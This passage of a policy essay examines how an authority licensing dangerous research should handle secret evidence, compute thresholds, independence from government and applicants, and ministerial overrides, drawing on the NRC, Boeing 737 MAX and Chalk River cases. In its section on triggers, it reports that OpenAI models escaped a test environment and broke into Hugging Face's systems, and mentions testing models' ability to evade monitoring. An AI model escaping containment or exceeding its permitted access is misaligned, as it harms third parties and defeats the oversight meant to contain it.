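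The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reached similar conclusions in 2023. According to Atanda and colleagues, it found that federal policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work, engaged researchers too late and offered little transparency. The board wanted a wider scope and clearer, faster guidance. It also found that risky privately funded research went largely unseen, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy to replace the 2017 review.

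The case suggests that an authority can publish its criteria while almost nobody can tell how it applies them. Researchers could read all eight criteria without learning how reviewers weighed risks against benefits, or how likely an enhanced pathogen had to be for the review to apply.

### Refusals based on secret evidence

An applicant may be entitled to know more than the public. Courts have mostly faced this question in cases about suspected terrorists, and the best-known example is the US no-fly list. Thirteen people sued after airlines refused to let them board. The government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list, and gave no reasons. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this denied them due process. The government had to tell them whether they were on the list and give them enough of the reasons for them to respond. The judge suggested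 unclassified summaries, or disclosure to lawyers with security clearance.

The government then changed its procedure so that Americans could learn whether they were on the No Fly List and, where possible, receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the remaining plaintiffs' challenge to the new procedure, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence and did not have to show the secret material to their lawyers. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not end a similar lawsuit just by taking a man off the list, because it had not shown that it would never put him back. An authority for dangerous research might similarly grant a licence late to avoid explaining an earlier refusal.

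In a closed hearing in a British court, the judge considers secret evidence without the person it concerns or that person's own lawyer present. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, sees the evidence and argues on the person's behalf. After seeing it, the advocate normally needs permission to discuss the case with the person. Parliament created the system in 1997 for immigration cases and extended it to ordinary civil cases in 2013.

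A special advocate who can't ask questions may be of little use. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a suspect under a control order, which restricts a person's movements without a criminal conviction. It held that he must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. But in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to extend this minimum to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. A refused research licence looks more like the second case, since it can end a career but does not confine anybody, so a British court might allow the authority to disclose very little.

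Research licensing has an advantage over these cases because most of the dangerous information in a refusal will come from the applicant's own proposal. The authority can therefore give her the full reasons privately without telling her anything new about her method. Refusals that rest on intelligence are harder, for example intelligence about a terrorist group's interest in the virus or about a member of her staff. Even then, she should get a summary specific enough for her to answer. A special advocate and a security-cleared scientist should see the rest, because a barrister alone would struggle to tell whether the intelligence service had misunderstood the biology.

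A licensing authority can withhold evidence from a published decision and still be open about what is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. Anthropic, the AI company that METR was evaluating, had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether any finding depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they know how much they are taking on trust. An authority could do the same for each decision, and count every year how many refusals rested on secret evidence.

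### Staying just under the line

If the authority publishes a threshold, people will know how much they can do without a licence, and some will stop just short of it. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, and estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Some firms may only have under-reported their staff, since the gap is smaller in other French records, but under-reporting is also a way to evade the threshold.

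Suppose a laboratory would like to run a project of size *c*, which is above the threshold *T*. Let *V* be the value of a project to the laboratory and *K* the cost of getting and keeping a licence. The laboratory will cut the project down to *T* if

*V*(*c*) − *V*(*T*) < *K*

If the size threshold for needing a licence is public, laboratories will shrink projects that are slightly above it and apply for licences for much bigger ones. This may be harmless, or even useful, if danger rises steadily with size. It is a problem if the smaller project is nearly as dangerous, or if a laboratory can split one large project into two small ones.

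AI laws often use a threshold of this kind. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Neither law requires a licence, but a licensing law could easily use the same threshold. The number of operations is objective, and a developer can estimate it before training starts.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A commenter on that post pointed out that the largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

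This looks more like a threshold that has become obsolete than like the French pattern. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, whereas a company trying to avoid the law would have stopped just below that number. Better algorithms let developers get more out of each operation. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

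If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, a threshold has to fall equally fast to keep catching the same ability:

*T*(*t*) = *T*(0) / *g*^*t*

With *g* = 3, chosen only for illustration, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 within three years. If it stayed at 10^26, companies would hardly need to evade it, because they could do dangerous research while staying well below it.

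### Updating, adding triggers and closing gaps

The obvious remedy is to let someone change the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering it to 10^25. At the illustrative rate, that would make up for only about two years of progress, so one cut is not enough. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its 10^25 threshold itself.

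Each reduction in the threshold brings in more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller companies and give richer ones an edge, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure undercut that comparison for most of Anthropic's models. The worry about small companies remains, but a law could address it by exempting developers below a certain revenue, provided that the authority can still regulate a small company with a dangerous model.

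Another remedy is to use several triggers, so that a project needs a licence if it meets any one of them. The choice of measures matters more than their number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objected that this leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on a general index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

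Developers can also easily make loss look worse, because customers don't pay for it. To look weaker on a test of finished models, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, of their ability to evade monitoring and of how much they speed up AI research. An authority for pathogens should also check how easily researchers could manipulate its triggers. Researchers can easily reword a project's stated purpose, but doing the experiment with a different virus would be much harder.

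Several triggers can all miss the same risk. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that Europe's rules might not cover the model OpenAI blamed. A law that applied only when a company released a model would miss accidents in testing, however many measures of capability it used.

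A general clause can fill such gaps by covering any work that is as dangerous as what the rules already list. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Such a broad definition is reasonable for a cap on computing, but in a licensing law it could force many harmless projects to apply.

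If unlicensed work is a crime, a vague rule about which work needs a licence is unfair. The law could solve this by making it an offence to continue without a licence only after the authority has notified the laboratory that its project needs one. The laboratory could challenge the notice in court. If several laboratories received similar notices, the authority would have good reason to turn them into a published rule, unless the rule would draw attention to a technique that few people had thought of. In that case, it could keep sending the notices privately.

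## How can the authority be kept independent of government and of applicants?

When an authority keeps some of its reasons secret, outsiders have to trust the people who run it. Ministers and applicants both have motives to influence those people. Their interests sometimes align, because government laboratories do some of the riskiest work on pathogens and would need licences too.

### Why keep ministers at a distance?

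A virologist who hires a team for a five-year project needs the rules to survive the next election. Ministers can promise that they will, but they or their successors can break the promise when it becomes awkward. The promise is easier to believe if ministers don't control the licences. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, calls this credible commitment. He also considers a less noble motive, which is that a government that expects to lose power may hand a policy to an agency so that its opponents can't easily change it, even if voters want them to.

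Independence also guards against a minister hurrying a friend's licence through or stalling a critic's. Evans and colleagues point to Canada, where Stephen Harper's government gagged scientists whose work had implications for climate policy.

An agency that both promotes and regulates an activity has a conflict of interest. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to do both for nuclear power. According to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, critics in the 1960s charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and siting were too weak, and by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. Until after the Fukushima disaster, Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators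 and the plant's operator.

Evans and colleagues apply the separation of powers to research. Elected politicians are tempted to suppress dissent, so constitutions let judges, who are less exposed to voters, strike down laws that suppress it. Regulators of research are tempted to exaggerate risks because they fear blame. Evans and colleagues therefore want the regulator to be independent of any agency that faces short-term electoral pressure, and staffed by people who have little to gain from exaggerating.

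Blame alone would be a weak basis for the analogy. The public will blame a licensing authority for an outbreak whether or not it answers to a minister, and an authority with no minister to share the blame may be even more cautious. Independence is a better remedy for a conflict of interest like NIH's, because a funder that also runs the advisory board has reason to play down risks.

### Six devices, and how governments get round them

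Fixed and staggered terms stop a new government from replacing everybody at once. Suppose an authority has *m* members (an odd number) who each serve *T* years, and their terms end at even intervals. A seat falls vacant every *T*/*m* years, so a government that fills each one with its own supporters has a majority after at most

(*m* + 1)/2 × *T*/*m* years

With staggered terms, a majority of seats on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five members with five-year terms, comes up for appointment over three years. For the Federal Reserve's board, which has seven seats with 14-year terms, it takes eight years, or two full presidential terms. These figures assume that members serve full terms, and many don't. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) counts only three early resignations between 1977 and 2010, but eight of the ten commissioners who have left since then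 went early. Members who hope for a second term also have a reason to please whoever reappoints them, which a single non-renewable term would remove.

For-cause removal means the government can dismiss members only for listed faults, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" in the United States. This prevents dismissal over an unwelcome decision, but a government can evade the rule by alleging a fault or by demoting the agency's head without dismissing her. Canada's government did the latter at its nuclear regulator in 2008.

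If several bodies share the power to appoint the authority's members, no single politician can fill it with allies. US presidents nominate the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. But a president or a Senate majority can leave seats empty, and parties can agree to divide the seats among their loyalists.

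It is harder for a government to punish an authority by cutting its budget if the authority has its own funds. The NRC recovers most of its costs through fees, although Congress still decides how much it may spend. Fees would work badly for a research authority. If the authority cost $20 million a year and recovered that from the 185 American researchers in the Maryland group's top tier, each would owe about $108,000. A levy on research funders, or a budget fixed for several years, would be more practical.

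An authority with its own staff does not have to rely on a ministry for its facts, but the government can still freeze hiring, offer buyouts or place its own people in key posts. The power to publish without outside clearance makes interference visible, though it does not prevent it.

### Does legal independence work in practice?

Gilardi scored regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors on an index of legal independence, including the agency head's terms of appointment and the agency's budget and powers. Regulators of electricity and telecoms tended to score higher than those for food safety, medicines and the environment. This fits the theory of credible commitment, because investors in a power grid want assurances that last for decades. It also suggests that governments have kept more control over regulators of physical hazards, which most resemble an authority for dangerous research.

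An index of statutes measures only formal independence. Gilardi and Maggetti, in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, distinguish this from de facto independence and argue that the law shapes an agency's behaviour without fully determining it. In a 2007 study of 16 Western European regulators, Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its links with regulators in other countries also played a part.

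Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the appointment of chief executives as a proxy for regulators' actual independence in Western Europe. They found that legal independence mattered a good deal for actual independence, as did the rule of law and the number of veto players (parties or institutions that must consent to a change in the law). But in 2015 the political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 countries, and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more legal independence. Apparently, governments take more care over who runs an agency when they can't give it orders.

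The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because a party member is not necessarily obedient and a neutral expert may be timid. But both rely on appointments, which are easier to count than informal pressure from ministers. For central banks, independence can be compared with inflation. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better guide to inflation.

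Nobody has a comparable measure for research licensing, where the result of a good decision may be that an outbreak never happens. Hanretty and Koop point out that the case for independent agencies requires legal independence to produce actual independence, actual independence to affect decisions, and those decisions to affect outcomes. Most of the evidence concerns whether legal independence produces actual independence.

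### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC is the best test case because it had most of the six devices and lost much of its independence within about a year. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, gave safety and licensing to the new NRC, and gave the promotion of nuclear power to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Congress began to change the NRC's task in 2024, when it passed the ADVANCE Act and instructed the agency to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump went much further in February 2025, when he required independent agencies to submit significant regulatory actions to the White House for review. Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that draft NRC rules now become public only once the White House agrees to them, and that the president settles any disagreement between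 the two.

Executive Order 14300 followed on 23 May 2025. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) records President Trump's complaints that the NRC guarded against remote risks without weighing the harm this caution did, and that charging applicants by the hour rewarded slow reviews. Only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Trump ordered a complete rewrite of the NRC's regulations, staff cuts, and an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, with caps on fees to enforce the deadlines. He also cut the agency's independent safety committee to the legal minimum.

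Three weeks later, on the evening of Friday 13 June, the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, by email. He read the message on Monday and called the dismissal illegal. According to Geiger, no president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned that summer, citing family reasons, though two people told Camacho that she was protesting or expected to be dismissed next. The departures left the NRC with three members, the minimum it needs to act legally. It also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff during 2025.

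The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power and which Congress had separated from the regulator, gained influence over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Department officials sat on a committee steering the NRC's reforms, and the NRC's new top lawyer came from the department. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that a department lawyer had spoken at a meeting of the NRC "rubber-stamping" reactors that the energy and defence departments had already approved, and that he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the lawyer had only proposed simultaneous reviews.

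Under a rule of October 2026, an applicant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can cite an earlier authorisation by either department as evidence that a design is safe, as the agency's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* explains. The applicant must still show how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's own requirements, and must account for any changes to the design or site. Approval is therefore not automatic, but the regulator now relies partly on a promoter's judgement. In November the agency announced a rule narrowing its safety committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

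Ho Nieh, whom Trump made NRC chairman in January 2026, rejects the criticism. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said (Acharya, 2026), and he insists that faster licensing has not compromised safety. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the agency was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem. The NRC has become quicker at some things, and finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors 21 months early. But White House control also caused delay. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, and it was still under White House review the following February.

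Nobody has shown that the NRC has licensed an unsafe reactor as a result. In September 2026, two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees asked for evidence that would help settle this, including staff objections and the safety committee's letters. They counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). With that many changes at once, a later accident would be hard to trace to any one of them. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* raises a more immediate danger, that people who stop trusting the regulator may also stop supporting nuclear power.

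### What is protection from dismissal now worth?

In the United States, a law against dismissal without cause would give the heads of a licensing authority very little protection. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on for dozens of agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it.

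The ruling formally covers only one commission. But the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and refusing a virologist a licence would surely count. *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), an essay by the law professor Jud Mathews in The Regulatory Review, concludes that the NRC is now an ordinary executive agency. It also concludes that accidents have become more likely, which is a forecast, though a reasonable one.

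The Federal Reserve kept its protection on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of its distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this as a narrow ruling that faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case. A new research authority could not claim the same protection on historical grounds, because it would have no history going back to the founders.

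An agency with no executive power may still be able to protect its members from dismissal, which suggests having an advisory board make the scientific judgement and someone else make the formal decision. By contrast, the government could dismiss members of the US biosecurity advisory board, who were special government employees, and in 2014 NIH dismissed the remaining original members. Evans and colleagues note that concern about the safety of gain-of-function research was growing at the time. Because these members had served since the board's early days, NIH could present the change as an ordinary rotation, and it may have been one. Fixed terms would have let outsiders tell whether it was.

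Congress can also protect independence through procedure. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members present) and a requirement for more than a simple majority. For a licensing authority, the effect of these rules depends on whether a licence is granted or refused by default. If three of five members belong to the president's party, the other two can block any approval when granting a licence needs four votes, but can force an approval when refusing one needs four.

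A quorum requirement also lets a president leave the authority unable to make decisions by dismissing enough members. This would stop all research if applicants have to wait for a decision, or let every pending project go ahead if silence counts as approval. A statute with tacit approval should therefore suspend the approval deadline whenever the authority lacks a quorum.

### When the applicants run the regulator

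A regulator is captured when it serves those it regulates instead of the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) made the classic economic argument that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise and reward politicians with votes and money, while each customer loses too little to organise against them. Stigler observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

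On this theory, capture can make a regulator too strict as well as too lenient. A university that already owns a level 4 laboratory might welcome containment rules that its rivals can't afford to meet.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars had become too quick to diagnose capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they define it as regulation that an industry repeatedly and deliberately turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, an investigator must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and provide evidence that the industry sought the shift and plausibly caused it. A decision that happens to please an applicant does not meet this test. Carpenter had earlier used a model to show that even an uncaptured drug regulator would approve the first treatments for a disease faster than later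 ones, which protects established firms.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. Abolition is a sensible answer only to strong capture.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied the US patent office, whose examiners grant or refuse applications much as a licensing authority would. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other prospective employers. These patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. The result is worrying for an authority whose staff might hope to return to university laboratories.

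Applicants can also influence a decision through the information they supply. The Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research's *Licensing procedure for genetically modified organisms turns out to be fallible* (2000) reports a study of Dutch licensing by philosophers at Leiden University. They found that the questions on the application form were so general that applicants partly decided which risks were relevant. The philosophers proposed that the authority keep its own list of questions, based on each way an organism could cause harm. One such question is whether an inserted gene could survive without the organism and pass to others.

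### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but has long delegated much of the checking. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. There were about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had let the software act on a single sensor's reading.

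The fullest investigation, published by the House of Representatives' transport committee in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not hear of it. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also described FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions.

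An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it properly. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. But a committee appointed by the US transport secretary found in January 2020 that delegation was sound, and doubted that the aircraft would have been safer if the FAA had done all the work itself.

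By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of capture is mixed. An agency can miss a danger because it was deceived or lacked expertise, without serving the company. The managers who overruled their engineers are better evidence of capture, as is the law Congress passed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, which expanded delegation after the industry lobbied for it. In that case the industry exerted its influence through elected politicians. In December 2020 Congress changed course, requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and forbidding companies to interfere with them.

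Research licensing would rely on delegation too. The Maryland scheme would have left most projects to local committees, whose members may work for the university that wants the grant. As in the 2020 reforms, the authority could approve committee members itself, protect them from retaliation and recheck a random sample of their decisions.

### Experts who are not applicants

By law, the chair and deputy chair of the UK embryo authority may not be doctors, embryo researchers or people who have funded such research. Those groups must fill at least a third of the other seats but fewer than half. This guarantees the authority expertise without letting the experts outvote everyone else. Barring funders from the top two posts is worth copying, because NIH funds American pathogen research.

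Conflict-of-interest rules deal with individual cases. Members should declare their interests and withdraw from applications by collaborators, rivals and recent employers, and staff should wait a year or two before joining a laboratory they have licensed. In a small field, however, these rules can exclude people with relevant expertise. Danielle Li (2017) studied grant review at NIH and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Excluding everybody with a connection could therefore make decisions worse.

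Li's result concerns grants, where a bad decision wastes money. A biased approval of work on a pandemic virus could do far more harm, so an authority should probably let an applicant's close colleagues give evidence but not vote. It could also use reviewers from other countries, who are less likely to compete for the same funds, although secrecy would limit what they could see.

Expertise inside the authority reduces its dependence on applicants. The FAA's trouble with MCAS suggests staff need to know enough to notice what an application leaves out. But scientists who stop doing research fall behind, and good ones can earn more elsewhere. A mix of permanent staff and scientists on fixed secondments would help, if the secondees never handle applications from their home institutions. At the NRC, three of the five present commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about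 a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. That experience may help them understand reactors better than their predecessors did, but it may also make them more sympathetic to the people who build them.

### Does insulation from ministers help the applicants?

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that a commission cut off from the president lacks political support, so it comes to depend on the industry it regulates once public interest fades. The Civil Aeronautics Board fits his account. It protected established airlines for decades, until President Carter appointed a reforming chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, and Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978.

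Japan's nuclear regulator, by contrast, sat inside a ministry and was still too close to the industry, because the ministry was too. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes a similar complaint about the White House's influence on the commission, which she describes as pressure from politicians and industry together. So insulating a regulator from ministers makes capture more likely when the ministers would have resisted the industry, and less likely when they are its allies.

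Governments fund pathogen research and run their own laboratories, so ministers are often allies of at least some applicants, which is a reason to insulate the authority from them. But the authority would still draw most of its experts from the field it licenses, and few voters follow virology closely enough to notice if it became too friendly to applicants. Regular audits of its approvals and refusals, by people whom neither ministers nor applicants choose, would make up for some of the scrutiny lost by ending ministers' oversight.

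## Should government be able to override a licensing decision?

If a minister can reverse a licensing authority's decisions, the authority can have little power even when its members are secure in their posts and it has its own money. An override is any act by which government reverses, replaces or avoids the authority's decision in a particular case. Governments have at least eight ways to do this.

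| Form of override | Example | How open is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The minister grants the licences | Animal research in Britain | Outsiders can't tell a political decision from an ordinary one |
| Direction in a single case | English ministers can direct the Environment Agency on a particular permit | Depends on whether the minister has to publish the direction |
| Taking the case over ("call-in") | New Zealand's 1996 Act on new organisms | Open, because the minister signs the decision |
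| General policy direction | Canadian cabinet directives to the nuclear regulator | Published, but it may have one case in view |
| Appeal to a minister | Refusals of planning permission in England | Open, but usually available only to the applicant |
| Special legislation | Canada's law of 2007 to restart a reactor | Open, after a debate |
| Exemption for the state's own projects | Many reactors of the US energy and defence departments | The exemption is public, but the projects may be secret |
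| Dismissal of the decision-maker | Canada's nuclear regulator in 2008 | Open, though the stated reason may not be the real one |

A government that lacks one of these powers can often use another. If it can't direct the regulator, it may be able to dismiss her, as American presidents can now do at most agencies.

### Reversing a refusal and reversing an approval

The effect of ministerial intervention depends heavily on its direction, as the worked example from the discussion of presumptions shows. Of 200 applications, 2 are dangerous, and the authority refuses the 21.6 projects that its review flags, including 1.8 of the dangerous ones. If ministers reverse one refusal in five for political reasons unrelated to danger, about four more safe projects go ahead, an increase of 2 per cent. The number of dangerous projects that go ahead rises from 0.2 to 0.56, almost three times as many. If the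 authority was right to refuse flagged projects, these reversals do more harm than good.

If ministers instead block one approval in five, they stop about 36 safe projects and reduce the number of dangerous ones that go ahead only from 0.2 to 0.16. That is a lot of lost research for very little safety, although the researchers can apply again after the next election.

Both calculations assume that the authority knows everything ministers know about the danger. If ministers know something it doesn't, for example because they have read intelligence reports, their interventions could lead to better decisions.

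### Britain: the minister is the licensor

The question of override hardly arises for animal research in Britain, because the Home Secretary grants the licences under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. Officials decide nearly all applications in the minister's name, weighing each project's likely harm to the animals against its expected benefit. An applicant who faces a refusal can put her case to a lawyer whom the minister appoints, but the minister still makes the final decision.

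Ministers have used this position to make policy without going to Parliament. In 1997 the government announced that it would license no more research on great apes, and by the end of 1998 it had stopped licensing tests of cosmetics and their ingredients. The government can also end or relax such a policy without an announcement, as the Home Office did in 2019 when it started to allow some tests of cosmetics ingredients again because of EU chemicals rules. Cruelty Free International, a campaign group, challenged the change in court, but a judge found it lawful in May 2023. Within two weeks, the Home Secretary had stopped new licences for such tests anyway.

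The advantage of the British system is that everybody knows which minister is responsible for a decision. However, the Home Office sends applicants the same letter whether its judgement was scientific or political, so they cannot tell which it was.

### Australia: nobody may direct the regulator

Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 is at the other end of the range. A single official, the Gene Technology Regulator, licenses work with genetically modified organisms, including viruses. Under section 30, the Regulator is "not subject to direction from anyone" on whether to issue a particular licence or on its conditions (Federal Register of Legislation, 2016). Section 56 bars the Regulator from issuing a licence unless satisfied that the risks can be managed to protect people and the environment.

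Ministers from the federal, state and territory governments steer the scheme together. They can issue policy guidelines, which the Regulator must consider, and policy principles, which require the Regulator to refuse any licence that conflicts with them. So ministers can block a whole class of licences by adopting a principle, but they can't make the Regulator approve anything, since section 56 would still apply. That imbalance seems right, because reversing refusals of pandemic research is much worse than blocking approvals.

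The Regulator faced its hardest political test in 2003, when it licensed two types of genetically modified canola for commercial growing. The Act covers health and the environment, but farmers also worried that foreign buyers would reject the crop. Most states banned commercial planting under their own laws, on marketing grounds. The two largest, New South Wales and Victoria, didn't let farmers grow the canola until 2008. The bans made the licences useless for several years, but they let states block the crop without pressing the Regulator to call it unsafe.

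The first official review of the scheme, in 2006, found that it was working well but recommended a faster route for emergencies, which Parliament created in the *Gene Technology Amendment Act 2007*. The third review, in 2018, recommended that regulation follow risk more closely. More than seven years later, the Australian Department of Health (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*, was still consulting on how to carry out that review's remaining recommendations. According to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's page on the same proposals, ministers from all nine governments that share control of the scheme must endorse the amending bill before it goes to the federal Parliament. This arrangement makes it hard for any one government to pressure the Regulator, but it also seems to make the rules slow to change.

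### The Chalk River reactor

The Canadian government once used three kinds of override on its nuclear regulator within six weeks. The National Research Universal reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, made radioactive isotopes that hospitals around the world used to diagnose and treat patients. State-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) operated the reactor, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, whose president was Linda Keen, licensed it. Both bodies reported to Parliament through the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn.

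In 2005 the Commission renewed the reactor's licence on condition that seven safety upgrades were working by the end of the year. In November 2007 an inspector read in an operating manual that two cooling pumps were not connected to the emergency power supply, which was supposed to survive an earthquake. On 19 November the reactor shut down for four days of routine maintenance. The Commission's staff were drafting a strong letter recommending that it stay shut, but AECL agreed to keep it shut before they sent the letter. CTV News later reported, in *Fired nuclear watchdog boss wants judicial review*, that Keen had ordered the shutdown, which makes the Commission sound more forceful than it was.

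After wavering over whether to connect both pumps, AECL decided on 7 December to ask to run with one. The Commission answered that this would require a safety case, a licence change and a hearing, which it offered to speed up. By then hospitals were running short of isotopes. On Saturday 8 December, Lunn asked Keen in a conference call for an immediate hearing to approve a restart. She replied that she was still waiting for AECL's application. AECL promised the papers for 13 December.

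On Monday the cabinet drew up a directive that required the Commission to take account of patients who depended on isotopes. Keen received it at 11 on Tuesday morning, and that afternoon ministers introduced a bill to restart the reactor. MPs questioned her in the chamber that evening, when she had seen only "a very preliminary copy" of the bill (openparliament.ca, 2007). The bill became law on Wednesday with the support of all parties, one day before AECL's papers were due, so Parliament overrode the Commission before it had made a decision.

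*An Act to permit the resumption and continuation of the operation* (Department of Justice Canada, 2007) allowed AECL to run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions on emergency power for the pumps. The Commission kept all its other powers. But the Act allowed a restart only if AECL was satisfied that it was safe, which left the operator to judge its own safety. The reactor restarted on 16 December. The Commission resumed full oversight on 11 April 2008 (Dalton, 2008, *Canadian Regulators Resume Full Oversight Of Research Reactor*). There was no accident in the meantime.

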